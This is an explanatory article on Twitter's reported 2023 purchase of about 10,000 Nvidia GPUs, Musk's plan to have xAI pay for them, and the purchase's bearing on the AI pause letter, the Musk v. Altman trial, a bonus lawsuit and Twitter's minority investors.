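# Twitter's 2023 purchase of about 10,000 Nvidia GPUs and Musk's plan to pay for it through xAI

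## What Twitter bought in spring 2023 and what it was for

In April 2023 Business Insider reported that Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought the previous October, had acquired about 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once and are used to train and run AI models. According to the report, Twitter wanted them for its own language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. The news drew attention partly because Musk had signed an open letter a few weeks earlier asking for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May 2023 Musk wrote an e-mail about having xAI, his new AI company, pay for the GPUs, which later became public through a lawsuit. The evidence for the purchase itself comes from anonymous sources, a public remark by Musk and, less directly, local government records about a data centre in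 Atlanta.

### The chips and the companies

Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, which requires doing the same simple sums for millions of pixels at once. Training a language model involves similar work. The model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers. At each step, the computer feeds in passages of text, has the model predict each next word or piece of a word, measures the error, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Most of this work is multiplying large grids of numbers. Many of the multiplications don't depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor. A single GPU would still take many years to train a large model, so developers link thousands of them, divide the work, and have the chips exchange results as they go. Ten thousand was a large number in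 early 2023; a UBS analysis cited by Wccftech that May estimated that training ChatGPT required about as many Nvidia GPUs.

Twitter was an unlikely buyer for such an order. Musk had bought the company for $44 billion and taken it private. He held the controlling stake, and outside investors held a minority, including the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal, Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey and Larry Ellison, the chairman of the software company Oracle. Figures for Musk's exact percentage are estimates, because a private company doesn't have to publish its share register. Banks lent about $13 billion of the purchase price, but Twitter was responsible for the debt and had to pay the interest from its own revenue.

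Twitter was short of cash. Data Center Dynamics noted that by March 2023 the company was reportedly $70 million behind on payments to Amazon Web Services, from which it rented computing. Musk had closed one of Twitter's three data centres, in Sacramento, on Christmas Eve to save money. In an April interview relayed by Wccftech, he said Twitter was roughly breaking even and might take in more cash than it spent that quarter. Even by his account the company had little to spare, and an outlay of tens of millions of dollars would have been comparable in size to its reported arrears to Amazon.

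By April, Musk had merged Twitter, Inc. into X Corp., a new Nevada company, though the service kept the Twitter name until July. X Corp.'s parent was another new company, X Holdings Corp., according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Founds X.AI, a New AI Startup* (2023). If Twitter did buy the GPUs, as the press reported, the legal buyer was probably X Corp.

Musk's AI company was formed at almost the same time. A Nevada filing dated 9 March 2023 registered X.AI Corp., with Musk as its only listed director and Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's family office, as its secretary. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* reported that the company had authority to sell 100 million shares. The filing came to light only on 14 April, a few days after the Business Insider story. Musk announced the company publicly in July under the name xAI, and its website described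 it as separate from X Corp. but working closely with it. When Business Insider's sources described an AI project inside Twitter, X.AI had already existed for a month and could have housed such a project, but hardly anyone outside Musk's circle knew of it.

### The Business Insider report

Business Insider's story spread to other outlets within a day or so. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project*, Musk had recently bought 10,000 GPUs for one of Twitter's two remaining data centres, and the company planned to train a generative AI (a system that produces text or images) on its own data. The two centres were in Atlanta and Portland, Oregon. Tom's Hardware gave Atlanta as the likelier destination and put the cost in the tens of millions of dollars.

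Nearly all of this comes from people whom Business Insider did not name. Republic World's *Twitter CEO Elon Musk buys thousands of GPUs* attributes the number of chips to two such sources. One person familiar with the matter said that the project was at an early stage. Another took the purchase as a sign that Musk was "committed" to it, since Twitter would have had little reason to spend so much on data-centre GPUs for anything but AI. Inferring the plan from the hardware is reasonable, but somebody who knew that a large order was going to a Twitter data centre would not necessarily have known which of Musk's companies the model was meant for.

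The sources said little about what the model would do. Reports mentioned two possible uses, improving Twitter's search function and helping its advertising business, but the outlets that retold the story differ on who proposed them. Fox Business' *Elon Musk buys thousands of GPUs for Twitter A.I. project* credits the sources, while Engadget presents both as Business Insider's own suggestions. Either way, both were guesses, and the project's purpose was unsettled or at least undisclosed. Twitter did not respond to Fox Business' request for comment.

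The hiring is better established, because several outlets reported it separately. Twitter had recruited two engineers, Igor Babuschkin and Manuel Kroiss, from DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Before the GPU story broke, the technology site The Information had reported that Musk was approaching researchers, including Babuschkin, about an alternative to ChatGPT, which he considered too "woke".

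Musk addressed the purchase that same week in a live audio interview on Twitter Spaces. Asked about the report of some 10,000 GPUs, he said that "everyone and their dog" seemed to be buying them, and that Twitter and Tesla certainly were. Tom's Hardware's *'Everyone and Their Dog is Buying GPUs,' Musk Says* treated this as a confirmation, but Musk confirmed only that Twitter was buying GPUs. He did not confirm the quantity or the price, or say what the chips were for. Mentioning Tesla, which needed GPUs for its self-driving software, made the purchase sound routine.

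### Price, maker and buyer

The reported cost of "tens of millions" of dollars is hard to reconcile with the reported purchase of about 10,000 chips. In 2023 Nvidia sold two main chips for training large models, the A100 and its faster successor, the H100. The FPS Review's *Elon Musk Purchases 10,000 GPUs for New Generative-AI Project at Twitter* valued the A100 at $10,000, which puts the total at $100 million, just above that range. For the H100, Tom's Hardware found a retail price of $30,603 at the dealer CDW and more than $40,000 on eBay, which would bring the total to about $306 million or over $400 million. None of these totals includes servers or networking.

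Large buyers do not pay retail prices, as Tom's Hardware pointed out about Twitter. A ten per cent discount on A100s would bring the total down to $90 million, which would reconcile the two reported figures. An order of H100s would have needed more than two-thirds off the CDW price to come in under $100 million, at a time when buyers on eBay were paying a premium to get one quickly. If both of Business Insider's figures are right, the chips were more probably A100s or something cheaper. But one of the figures may be wrong, or the cost may have covered only a deposit or a first delivery, and the April coverage does not show which explanation is correct.

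No source identified the GPU model at the time. Tom's Hardware wrote that the exact hardware was unknown and labelled its own guess, the H100 or something similar, as speculation. Data Center Dynamics observed that the reports named no supplier either. A few days later, a different set of anonymous sources with knowledge of the move told the Financial Times that Musk had secured thousands of GPUs from Nvidia, according to *Elon Musk plans artificial intelligence start-up to rival OpenAI*, Today in the Markets' repost of the newspaper's 14 April article. Nvidia declined to comment, according to a Reuters account carried by Zee News. The identification is easy to believe because Nvidia dominated the market for training chips, but it does not come from the company or from any purchase record.

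The Financial Times also differed on whose chips they were, reporting that Musk had obtained the GPUs for a new start-up that would compete with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. People familiar with his thinking said the venture was separate from his other companies, though it might train its model on Twitter's content and draw on Tesla for computing. Musk was talking to investors in SpaceX and Tesla about funding it, which would make little sense for an internal Twitter project. When Musk announced xAI in July, Fortune (2023) repeated the claim that he had acquired thousands of Nvidia processors "for the new project".

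Data Center Dynamics, reporting on the Business Insider story, had already said it was unclear whether Musk had bought the GPUs himself or through Twitter. The articles do not settle whether there was one order or two, one for each company. It seems more likely that both newspapers' sources were describing the same chips, since the two reports appeared within days of each other, gave compatible quantities, and named the same recruit, Babuschkin. If so, Twitter placed the order, or at least housed the chips, while Musk was already planning to build the model elsewhere. Musk returned to the question of who should pay in his e-mail the following month.

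### Isaacson's account

*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), which TIME adapted from Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk*, draws on Isaacson's conversations with Musk while he was following him for the book. It describes a meeting in Austin in March 2023, the month Musk registered X.AI. Musk wondered aloud whether Twitter deserved so much of his time now that AI was arriving. He said he was "starting an AI company" because he needed to work on making AI safe. He had recruited Babuschkin personally, and he told Isaacson that he would run the company himself.

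In this account, Twitter is mainly a source of data. It held more than a trillion posts, with 500 million added each day, and offered a place to test how people respond to a chatbot's answers. Musk told Isaacson that he recognised the value of this data only after he bought the company, as "a side benefit". In January 2023 he held a series of late-night meetings with Twitter's engineers on how to charge outsiders for access, partly for the revenue and partly to keep Google and Microsoft from improving their chatbots with the data.

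In April, the month of the GPU story, Musk gave Babuschkin's team three goals. One was a bot that completes computer code as a programmer types, and another was a politically neutral chatbot to compete with OpenAI's GPT series. The most ambitious was a form of artificial general intelligence, a system able to reason across many kinds of task, guided by the pursuit of truth.

Isaacson and Business Insider both describe a language model being developed in early 2023, with Twitter's posts as training data and an engineer from DeepMind working on it. They disagree about which company the project belonged to and what it was for. Isaacson assigns the team and its goals to xAI, and he doesn't mention better search, better advertising or the purchase of 10,000 GPUs. His closest reference to the chips is a remark that Tesla and Twitter together could supply both the data and the processing capacity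 for Musk's AI plans, which is consistent with a purchase by Twitter but isn't evidence of one.

His account has the advantage of a named witness who spoke with Musk at the time. But it appeared in September, two months after Musk had publicly presented xAI as a separate company, and it relies heavily on how Musk described his own intentions. Business Insider's sources were anonymous and probably saw only part of the plan, but they spoke before there was an official version to match. Both accounts can be right if, in April, the engineers and hardware were at Twitter and the company they would belong to existed mostly as a filing in Nevada.

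### Where the chips went

The best-known product of the effort is Grok, the chatbot that xAI launched in late 2023 for paying users of X (formerly Twitter). Its first version seems to have relied heavily on rented machines. By May 2023, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Wccftech, X.AI had taken up Oracle's spare GPU servers, leaving start-ups that had wanted them to look elsewhere. In December, Quartz reported, Ellison told Oracle's investors that his company had found xAI enough Nvidia GPUs "to bring up the first version" of Grok, and that xAI had wanted many more. *Grok-1 code and model weights release* (Willison, 2024) quotes xAI's statement that it trained the underlying model, Grok-1, from scratch in October 2023. Ellison's remark does not rule out that chips X owned were also used, but it means that one cannot assume the April purchase produced Grok.

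X's own AI hardware appears in the records of Fulton County, Georgia, where the company was seeking a property tax reduction. X Corp. asked Develop Fulton, the county's development agency, for a $700 million bond resolution covering equipment for "high-performance computing and Artificial Intelligence (AI) products for the X platform", according to the agency's minutes. X was also considering Portland, so the two candidate sites were the data centres named in the April coverage. X's project lead told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that all but $200 million worth of the equipment had already arrived in Atlanta while the request was pending. X said the products it had in mind were language models and semantic search, which finds results by meaning instead of exact words. This gives some support to Business Insider's suggestion about search.

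The research group Epoch AI, which tracks large computing sites, puts the Atlanta cluster at 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 A100s, based on documents submitted to the county. That total is close to the 10,000 GPUs of April 2023, but the costs are very different. The cluster's $700 million comes to about $56,000 per chip, presumably with servers and networking included, and is at least seven times the most that "tens of millions" could mean. If the April order was for A100s, as the reported cost suggests, at most about a seventh of it can be in the Atlanta cluster as Epoch AI describes it. An order for H100s would match the cluster well, but then Business Insider's sources had the price badly wrong or knew only of a first payment.

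The H100s may instead have come from an order meant for Tesla. In the summer of 2023, Musk asked Nvidia to send X more than $500 million worth of GPUs that it had set aside for Tesla, according to CNBC reporting cited in *Elon Musk’s xAI is buying equipment—and getting a tax break* (Mathews, 2025). The equipment that had reached Atlanta by the time of the tax request was worth close to that amount. Mathews could not establish whether the Tesla chips went there, and no document connects either order to the machines in the building.

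xAI joined the Atlanta arrangement later. The chairman of Develop Fulton, Kwanza Hall, told Mathews in January 2025 that the company had entered the talks "probably nine months ago", which would be around April 2024, a year after the reported purchase. The final agreement, dated the day after Christmas 2024, covers equipment that X and xAI had both bought, and Hall recalled xAI saying that it would use the centre at least partly to train Grok. Mathews could not determine whether the two companies ran separate workloads there or shared the machines. By then xAI's needs had far outgrown the site in any case. Musk said in 2024 that training Grok 2 took about 20,000 H100s and that Grok 3 would need 100,000, as Data Center Dynamics reported, while Epoch AI found no significant change to the Atlanta building as late as July 2026.

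## Whether the purchase contradicted the pause letter

Several outlets contrasted the GPU purchase with the open letter Musk had signed the month before. The FPS Review saw "some level of hypocrisy" in the purchase, and iPhone in Canada's *Elon Musk Purchases 10,000 GPUs for AI Project at Twitter, Says Report* (2023) said it contradicted Musk's recent calls for regulation. The letter's terms were much narrower than either outlet suggested. The FPS Review described it as a call to pause AI research, and iPhone in Canada described it as a call to halt AI training across the industry.

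People who call Musk a hypocrite over this purchase may mean that Twitter broke the letter's terms, that Musk was preparing to train a large model once a pause ended, or that he signed to slow his rivals. There is no evidence that Twitter broke the terms, and although there is good evidence that Musk was preparing to train a model, the letter did not forbid that. The evidence that he signed to slow his rivals is circumstantial.

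### What the letter asked for

The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls on "all AI labs" to pause immediately, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit how the labs applied them.

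The signatories said explicitly that they did not want to pause AI development in general. They wanted research to continue on making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret. On 31 March the Future of Life Institute narrowed the scope further in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Companies could go on using systems already on the market, and the request concerned only "a very small pool of actors" able to train models beyond GPT-4. To explain "more powerful", the institute pointed to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and suggested that a pause could apply above some threshold, which it did not specify. It also warned that the answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views, so they are a better guide to what the drafters meant than to what Musk thought he was signing.

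The letter does not ask anyone to stop buying chips, but two passages concern computing power. One asks for oversight and tracking of "large pools of computational capability", which describes 10,000 GPUs. The other quotes OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the computing used for new models. The signatories responded that the time for such an agreement had come.

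### The order of events

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Date of the Nevada filing that registered X.AI Corp. |
| 22 March | Date printed on the pause letter |
| 29 March | News outlets report the letter |
| 11 April | Business Insider's report on the GPUs is in circulation |
| 14 April | The X.AI filing becomes public |
| 17 April | Fox News airs an interview in which Musk describes "TruthGPT" |
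| 12 July | Musk announces xAI |
| 22 September | Six months have passed since the letter's printed date |

The exact day Musk signed the letter is uncertain because its printed date is a week before Fortune (2023) and others covered it. The institute said it had circulated the text under embargo and that somebody shared it on social media too early. Pranksters added false names to the list of signatories in the confusion, but Musk's signature was genuine, and he did not dispute it when a lawyer asked him about it in court three years later.

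Musk had registered the AI company X.AI 13 days before the letter's printed date. Readers who saw his name on the letter when it came out had no way of knowing this.

### Whether Twitter broke the terms

Twitter could buy GPUs without training a model on them, and no evidence has emerged that it used these chips to train a model more powerful than GPT-4 during the six months. The first Grok model dates from October 2023 and scored below GPT-4 in xAI's own tests. The leading labs did not agree to a pause, and no government imposed one.

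Still, it is worth asking whether 10,000 GPUs would have been enough to break the terms if Twitter had tried. The following calculation is only an illustration, because no source identified the chips. The time a training run takes is the total number of operations divided by the number the cluster can perform each second:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

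Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) used the same precision for comparisons with GPT-4. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so the calculation assumes 35 per cent of peak speed.

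10,000 × 312 trillion × 0.35 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

At that rate, matching GPT-4's training compute would take about 210 days, roughly a month longer than the pause. With H100s, which peak at about 989 trillion operations a second, it would take about 67 days. A run that began on 11 April would have ended in early November on A100s or in mid-June on H100s. Neither length is unusual for a large model, since Epoch AI assumes runs of two to nine months in its projections.

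In practice Twitter would have needed longer, because the calculation leaves out delivery, installation, the network linking the chips, and the smaller trial runs that engineers do before committing a whole cluster for months. It also leaves out staff, and the press had named only two recruits. But better training methods could have produced a model as capable as GPT-4 with fewer operations. The run on A100s would also fit into six months if utilisation were 41 per cent instead of the assumed 35.

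The signatories asked labs to stop training such systems, so a company that started work on one in April would have gone against the letter from the first day, even if the run lasted beyond the six months and finished in November. The calculation does show that, with working H100s, Twitter would have had the hardware to join the small group of developers the institute had in mind within months.

### Preparing to train

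The charge that Musk was preparing to compete fits the facts better. A company that wants to train a large model in the autumn must order its chips well before then, and a pause would have given a newcomer time to install them while the leading labs paused their work. On 12 April, Silicon Republic's *Musk could take on OpenAI with generative AI investment* (2023) described the purchase as an investment meant to let Twitter compete with OpenAI. Musk was equipping a new competitor even though he was one of the best-known signatories of the letter, which asked the industry to step back from a "dangerous race" to ever-larger models.

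But a six-month pause implies that training may resume afterwards, and a developer would need chips to resume it. Twitter might also have used the GPUs for purposes outside the pause, such as better search or a model smaller than GPT-4. This is a fair defence of the purchase, but a weaker one of the larger plan. The artificial general intelligence that Musk wanted from his AI team, by Isaacson's account, would eventually have had to go beyond GPT-4.

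A defender could also say that Musk had asked for a rule that would bind everyone, and that a person can support a rule without following it alone. Somebody who votes for higher taxes need not send the treasury extra money. The letter's wording gives this some support, since the pause was to include all key actors. The Future of Life Institute suggested that the labs might welcome a pause but feel competitive pressure to carry on, which a public commitment by all of them would relieve. But OpenAI and Google could have used the same defence, and if every developer waits for the others, the race that the letter was meant to stop continues. Musk could at least have said publicly that his own company would join a pause if the others did.

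Musk explained several times why he was starting an AI company. He cited safety to Isaacson in March. In the interview that Fox News aired on 17 April, he told Tucker Carlson that he would build "TruthGPT", an AI that seeks the truth and tries to understand the universe. He argued that such a system would be unlikely to wipe out humanity because it would find people interesting, and he presented it as a third option alongside Google and Microsoft-backed OpenAI. In July, in a live audio talk on Twitter around the launch of xAI, he said he would pause development of the most advanced AI if he could, but a pause did not seem realistic, so xAI would build its own.

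The July explanation makes sense as a reason to continue with xAI after the labs had ignored the letter, but it does not explain why Musk started the company. He had registered it before the letter's printed date, and news of the GPUs came out less than three weeks after that date, when nobody could be sure how governments or the labs would respond. Musk may have expected them to refuse. If so, he signed to put his opinion on record while already acting on the assumption that the letter would fail. That position is consistent, but readers of the letter in March could not have known that he held it.

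### Slowing rivals

The most serious accusation is that Musk wanted the pause because it would hold back OpenAI while his own company caught up. A pause on models beyond GPT-4 would have delayed the leading labs but had almost no effect on X.AI, which had no model. Some evidence on the timing emerged in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

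Some of the evidence comes from Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink and the mother of four of his children, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. In February 2023, the month before the letter, she texted a friend that she had to resign from the board because Musk's "effort has become well known", according to trial evidence quoted by KRDO. She also wrote that Musk was starting "a competitive effort" and would recruit from OpenAI (Hinchliffe, 2026, *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood*). These texts are better evidence than most of what the two sides said later, because she wrote them privately to a friend before the lawsuit. They show that Musk had a rival company under way when he signed the letter, but they do not mention the letter or his reasons for signing it.

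According to the live blog *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk during cross-examination why he had not disclosed his plans for xAI when he signed the letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" and that hundreds of other people had signed it. The blog says that he signed shortly before incorporating xAI, but the date on the Nevada filing suggests he signed afterward, which makes the omission harder to excuse. Musk is right that the letter had no legal force, but that does not explain why he kept the company quiet. If he dismisses the letter as non-binding, he can hardly expect his rivals to have taken it more seriously.

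In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) alleged that he could not bear the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and set out to build "a direct competitor" for his own benefit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified in May 2026 that Musk had tried to kill the organisation, and mentioned xAI and the attempts to hire away its staff, as reported in OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). As Musk's opponent in court, OpenAI had an interest in presenting his safety concerns as a cover for competition. The dates and Zilis's texts support its claim that he was building a rival, but its claim about his motives remains an allegation.

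There are reasons to doubt that the letter was a competitive manoeuvre. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with outside experts, and the other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. Musk had given the institute $10 million in 2015, but nothing shows that he shaped the text. Many people with no competing company also signed, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who later appeared as Musk's expert witness. Musk's worries about AI also long predated xAI. He testified that he had raised them with President Obama in 2015, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The institute thought six months was too short for anyone to catch up, although it was answering a question about other countries. Twitter could barely have repeated GPT-4's training in that time with A100s, even if the chips had been running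 from the first day.

Musk could have had mixed motives, fearing advanced AI and wanting a pause while also noticing that a pause would suit his new company. Whatever his reasons, he had a conflict of interest that he did not disclose.

His testimony also exposed a tension between xAI and his stated view of safety. According to Axios, he said that people who build artificial general intelligence should not have to produce financial returns. Yet he confirmed under cross-examination that xAI was a for-profit business. When Savitt asked why he had never formed a non-profit for the purpose, Musk replied, "I created OpenAI." The Mendocino Voice (2026) called this his best moment of the cross-examination. His answer explains why he saw no need for a second non-profit, but not why xAI had to be run for profit.

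The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, noticed the same tension. Before the jury came in on 30 April, Musk's lawyer argued that Russell should be allowed to testify about the risk of human extinction. She called it "ironic" that Musk was creating a company "in the exact same space" despite those risks, Seetharaman, Bensinger and colleagues (2026) reported. Her remark was made during argument and was not a finding, and she did not allow the testimony because the trial was not about AI safety. The jury sided with OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, KTVU's *Live updates* reported, so it never had to decide why he started xAI or signed the letter.

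## The May 2023 e-mail and the lawsuit that made it public

Musk's e-mail about having xAI pay for the GPUs became public as an exhibit in *Schobinger v. Twitter*, a lawsuit over unpaid staff bonuses in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The e-mail's date, author and subject are known, but its wording could not be checked, and its recipients and any message it answered are unconfirmed.

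The e-mail is still useful because the April reports relied on unnamed people. Musk would have had little reason to discuss moving the cost to xAI unless Twitter had paid for the chips or expected to, so the e-mail makes it more likely that Twitter was the buyer. It also connects xAI with the chips two months before Musk announced the company. That connection fits the Financial Times' report that he had obtained GPUs for a new start-up, and it suggests that the two newspapers' sources were describing the same order. Musk wrote the e-mail before the bonus suit began, so he was not writing with that case in mind.

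It is harder to say how firm the plan was. Musk was still running Twitter in May and was the only listed director of X.AI Corp., so he could have decided the matter himself. But X.AI was about two months old, and in April he was reportedly still talking to investors about funding it. If the company had little money yet, a commitment that it would pay depended on what Musk or others later put in. He may also have been suggesting an idea, or reassuring a colleague worried about a large bill when Twitter was already behind on its payments.

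"Bearing the cost" could also mean several things. xAI could have bought the chips from Twitter, in which case xAI would have owned them and there should be a sale price. It could have reimbursed Twitter for the purchase, which would not by itself settle who owned the chips. Or it could have paid Twitter over time to use them, in which case Twitter would have had to fund the purchase up front and bear the risk that the chips would lose value. Without the e-mail's wording, one cannot tell which of these it meant, or whether it specified an amount or gave formal approval.

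X's later actions don't settle the question. According to Fortune (2025), X planned the 2023 purchase of the Atlanta equipment and sought the tax break. That is surprising if xAI was supposed to pay for all the AI hardware from May onwards, but less so if xAI was going to rent the machines or if Musk's plan covered only the chips bought that spring. Musk may also have dropped the plan. The companies were closely entangled in other ways too. Fortune cites a report by The Verge that xAI's staff were X employees on paper, carried X laptops and had access to X's code. A payment for GPUs would therefore have covered only part of what xAI was getting from X.

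### The bonus case

Mark Schobinger was Twitter's senior director of compensation until he left in May 2023, the month of the e-mail. On 20 June he sued Twitter, Inc. and X Corp. on behalf of himself and other employees (*Class Action Complaint*, 2023). He alleged that Twitter had promised staff half of their target bonuses for 2022 if they stayed through Musk's takeover, and that it never paid. According to Courthouse News, he said that managers made the promise both before and after the takeover, and that he turned down other jobs because of it.

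Both sides accepted that the written bonus plan left payment to the company's discretion. Schobinger's case depended on whether the later promises had removed that discretion. In August 2023 the company asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could change or deny the bonuses, according to Law360's case history, *Schobinger v. Twitter, Inc. et al*. Its lawyers also argued that an oral promise was not a contract and that Texas law should apply.

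Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed on 22 December. In his three-page *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2023), he applied California law and let the breach of contract claim go ahead. He dismissed a second claim, for promissory estoppel, which can make a promise enforceable without a contract when somebody has reasonably relied on it. Schobinger could revise and refile that claim.

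Some of the coverage made this sound like a verdict. Insurance Journal (2023) began its article by saying a judge had ruled that Twitter "violated contracts", though it later explained that he had denied a motion to dismiss. On such a motion, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim, so the allegations have not yet been proved. *Musk's X Can't Escape Suit Over Unpaid Employee Bonuses* (Nayak, 2023) correctly reported that X had to face the suit. *Birdwatch Note* (Birdwatch Archive, 2023) preserves a note that an X user proposed to correct a post on the same point.

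In August 2024 Schobinger asked to represent a class of about 2,200 employees. X replied that he had eliminated the bonuses himself. At a hearing on 3 October, Judge Chhabria told Schobinger's lawyer that she might have put her client "in legal jeopardy", and on 16 October the judge denied the request.

The order, which Athrappully quotes in *Court Denies Class Action Status For Lawsuit Against Twitter*, describes how Schobinger had argued against paying the bonus. In November 2022 he wrote to Twitter's head of "People Experience" that the bonus was entirely up to Musk and that he recommended against paying it. There was evidence that he told Musk in a January 2023 meeting that the company need not pay. The next month he sent several executives a white paper that called not paying "prudent". At his deposition (sworn questioning before trial), he tried to explain how he could have believed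 he was owed a bonus while advising the company not to pay it. Chhabria thought the explanation was probably untrue, but wrote that even if it was true, Schobinger was "the worst possible candidate" to represent his former colleagues. Many of them had also agreed to take disputes to private arbitration, and some had given up the right to join a class action.

### Why the e-mail was in the file

It is unconfirmed which side filed the e-mail or with which motion. It is unlikely to have been filed with the motion to dismiss, because at that stage the judge was considering Schobinger's allegations and had little use for internal company documents. The arguments over class status in autumn 2024 or the later dispute over documents are more plausible. Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that republishes company messages from public records, does not help date the filing, because the latest Musk e-mail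 in its index is from November 2022.

Either side could have used the e-mail. Twitter's staff would normally have received their 2022 bonuses in early 2023, just before the GPU purchase was reported. If the company said it could not afford the bonuses, Schobinger could point to the tens of millions of dollars spent on chips. X could cite the same e-mail in reply, since a plan for xAI to pay would suggest that the GPUs were not a sign of spare money at Twitter.

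Neither argument would have decided the case, because whether a company owes the money depends on whether it made a binding promise or kept its discretion, not on how much cash it has. Twitter's finances would have mattered more as background, for example to show why managers decided as they did. The lawyers may also have filed the e-mail for a reason unrelated to the GPUs, since lawyers usually attach a whole message or thread even when they need only one line. This one might have contained something about pay or budgets.

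### How the case ended

Schobinger tried to get more of Twitter's internal records. In a joint letter to the court on 9 December 2024, the two sides described a dispute over two of his document requests and his wish to question another witness, Mason Eaves, according to the court's *Order on Joint Discovery Letter*. In January 2025 a magistrate judge, who handles such disputes for the main judge, refused to make X hand over Twitter management's communications or financial records, Law360 reported. The financial records might have shown any payment from xAI, but the requests were about bonuses and might not have covered it.

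By March, Schobinger wanted to drop the suit. X asked the court to sanction him for what it called "vexatious conduct", arguing that he had known from the start that his case was baseless. His side replied that X had refused to let him change his class request or withdraw his claims. In May 2025 the court let him drop the case and rejected X's request for sanctions.

No known ruling dealt with the GPUs. Chhabria ruled in 2023 on whether Schobinger had a valid claim and in 2024 on who could represent the employees, and Law360 mentions neither GPUs nor xAI in its history of the case. The suit ended before trial, so no jury decided what Musk meant in the e-mail or whether xAI ever paid.

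## What paying through xAI meant for Twitter's other investors

Musk controlled both Twitter and xAI, so which company paid for the GPUs mattered less to him than to Twitter's outside investors. They held a minority of Twitter and had no automatic share in xAI. Musk's plan could have helped or hurt them, depending on the price, the timing and which company kept the chips.

### Why the deal needed checking

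When two unrelated companies trade, the buyer wants a low price and the seller a high one, and each limits what the other can get. A related-party transaction, in which one party controls the other or the same person controls both, lacks that bargaining. The person in control also has a reason to favour whichever company he owns more of. If Musk owned a fraction *t* of Twitter and a fraction *a* of xAI, then moving an amount of value *V* from Twitter to xAI would change his own wealth by

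V × (a − t)

With 75 per cent of Twitter and all of xAI, Musk would gain 25 cents for every dollar moved from Twitter to xAI, and Twitter's outside investors would lose that 25 cents. His incentive to move money would shrink as xAI sold shares to others, and it would reverse if his stake in xAI fell below his stake in Twitter. Having this motive is not evidence that he acted on it.

The usual safeguards are to tell the other owners about the deal, have people with no stake in it approve it, and charge what a stranger would pay. American companies that sell shares to the public must generally disclose related-party deals worth more than $120,000. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, uses this threshold. Twitter had been private since October 2022, so it did not have to disclose such deals to the public.

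### The rules for X Corp.

X Corp. was a Nevada company, and Nevada allows such deals. Under the Nevada Legislature's *NRS 78.140* (2021), a contract between two companies is not void solely because they share a director or because a director of one has a financial interest in the other. The contract stands if directors without a stake approve it in good faith, knowing about the conflict, or if shareholders with a majority of the votes do the same. The interested director's own votes count toward that majority. Without either approval, the contract can still stand if it was fair to the company at the time.

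Musk was a director and officer of both X and xAI before they merged, and he held a majority of the votes in each, according to SpaceX. The statute therefore covered a deal between them, and he could have approved it with his own votes if the shareholders knew of his interest and he acted in good faith. There may have been no independent directors to approve it. Musk had made himself Twitter's sole director when he bought it, and it is unclear whether X Corp. had any others in May 2023.

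That would leave the fairness of the price as the main protection for outside investors. In a dispute over a building contract between a company and a firm its directors owned, the Nevada Supreme Court (1976) held that such a contract is valid if it was fair to the company when the parties made it. For the GPUs, a court would compare the price with what the chips were worth on the day of the agreement. Later changes in chip prices, or in the value of xAI, would not count. Even if the deal was unfair, Musk would generally be liable for damages only if his conduct involved fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law, under section 78.138 of the same code (Nevada Legislature, 2024).

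Directors and officers also may not take a business opportunity that belongs to their company. Courts often consider whether the opportunity was in the company's line of business, whether the company could afford it, and whether the director used company resources to pursue it. Twitter's investors could have argued that Musk used its posts, its engineers and, if Twitter had paid for them, its GPUs to build xAI. Musk could have answered that Twitter was a social network and could barely cover its bills, while an AI laboratory needs far more money than 10,000 chips cost. By late November 2024, xAI was about to reach $11 billion in total investment, according to *Musk's Twitter takeover investors set to benefit from huge xAI valuation* (2024). Nevada lets a company give up its claim to certain kinds of opportunity in advance, and X Corp. may have done so.

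The plan also mattered to Twitter's lenders. Cyprus Mail's *Wall Street banks offload final portion of Musk's X debt* (2025) lists the $13 billion of buyout debt as a $6.5 billion secured term loan, $3 billion of other secured loans, a $3 billion unsecured loan and a $500 million credit line. Buyout loans often require the borrower to deal with its owner's other companies only on terms it could get from a stranger, since the owner could otherwise move cash or collateral out of the lenders' reach. Whether Twitter's loans had such a limit is unconfirmed.

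Applying any of these rules would require X Corp.'s board minutes, its agreements with shareholders and lenders, any contract it had with xAI, and the date and amount of any payment, none of which are public.

### A worked example

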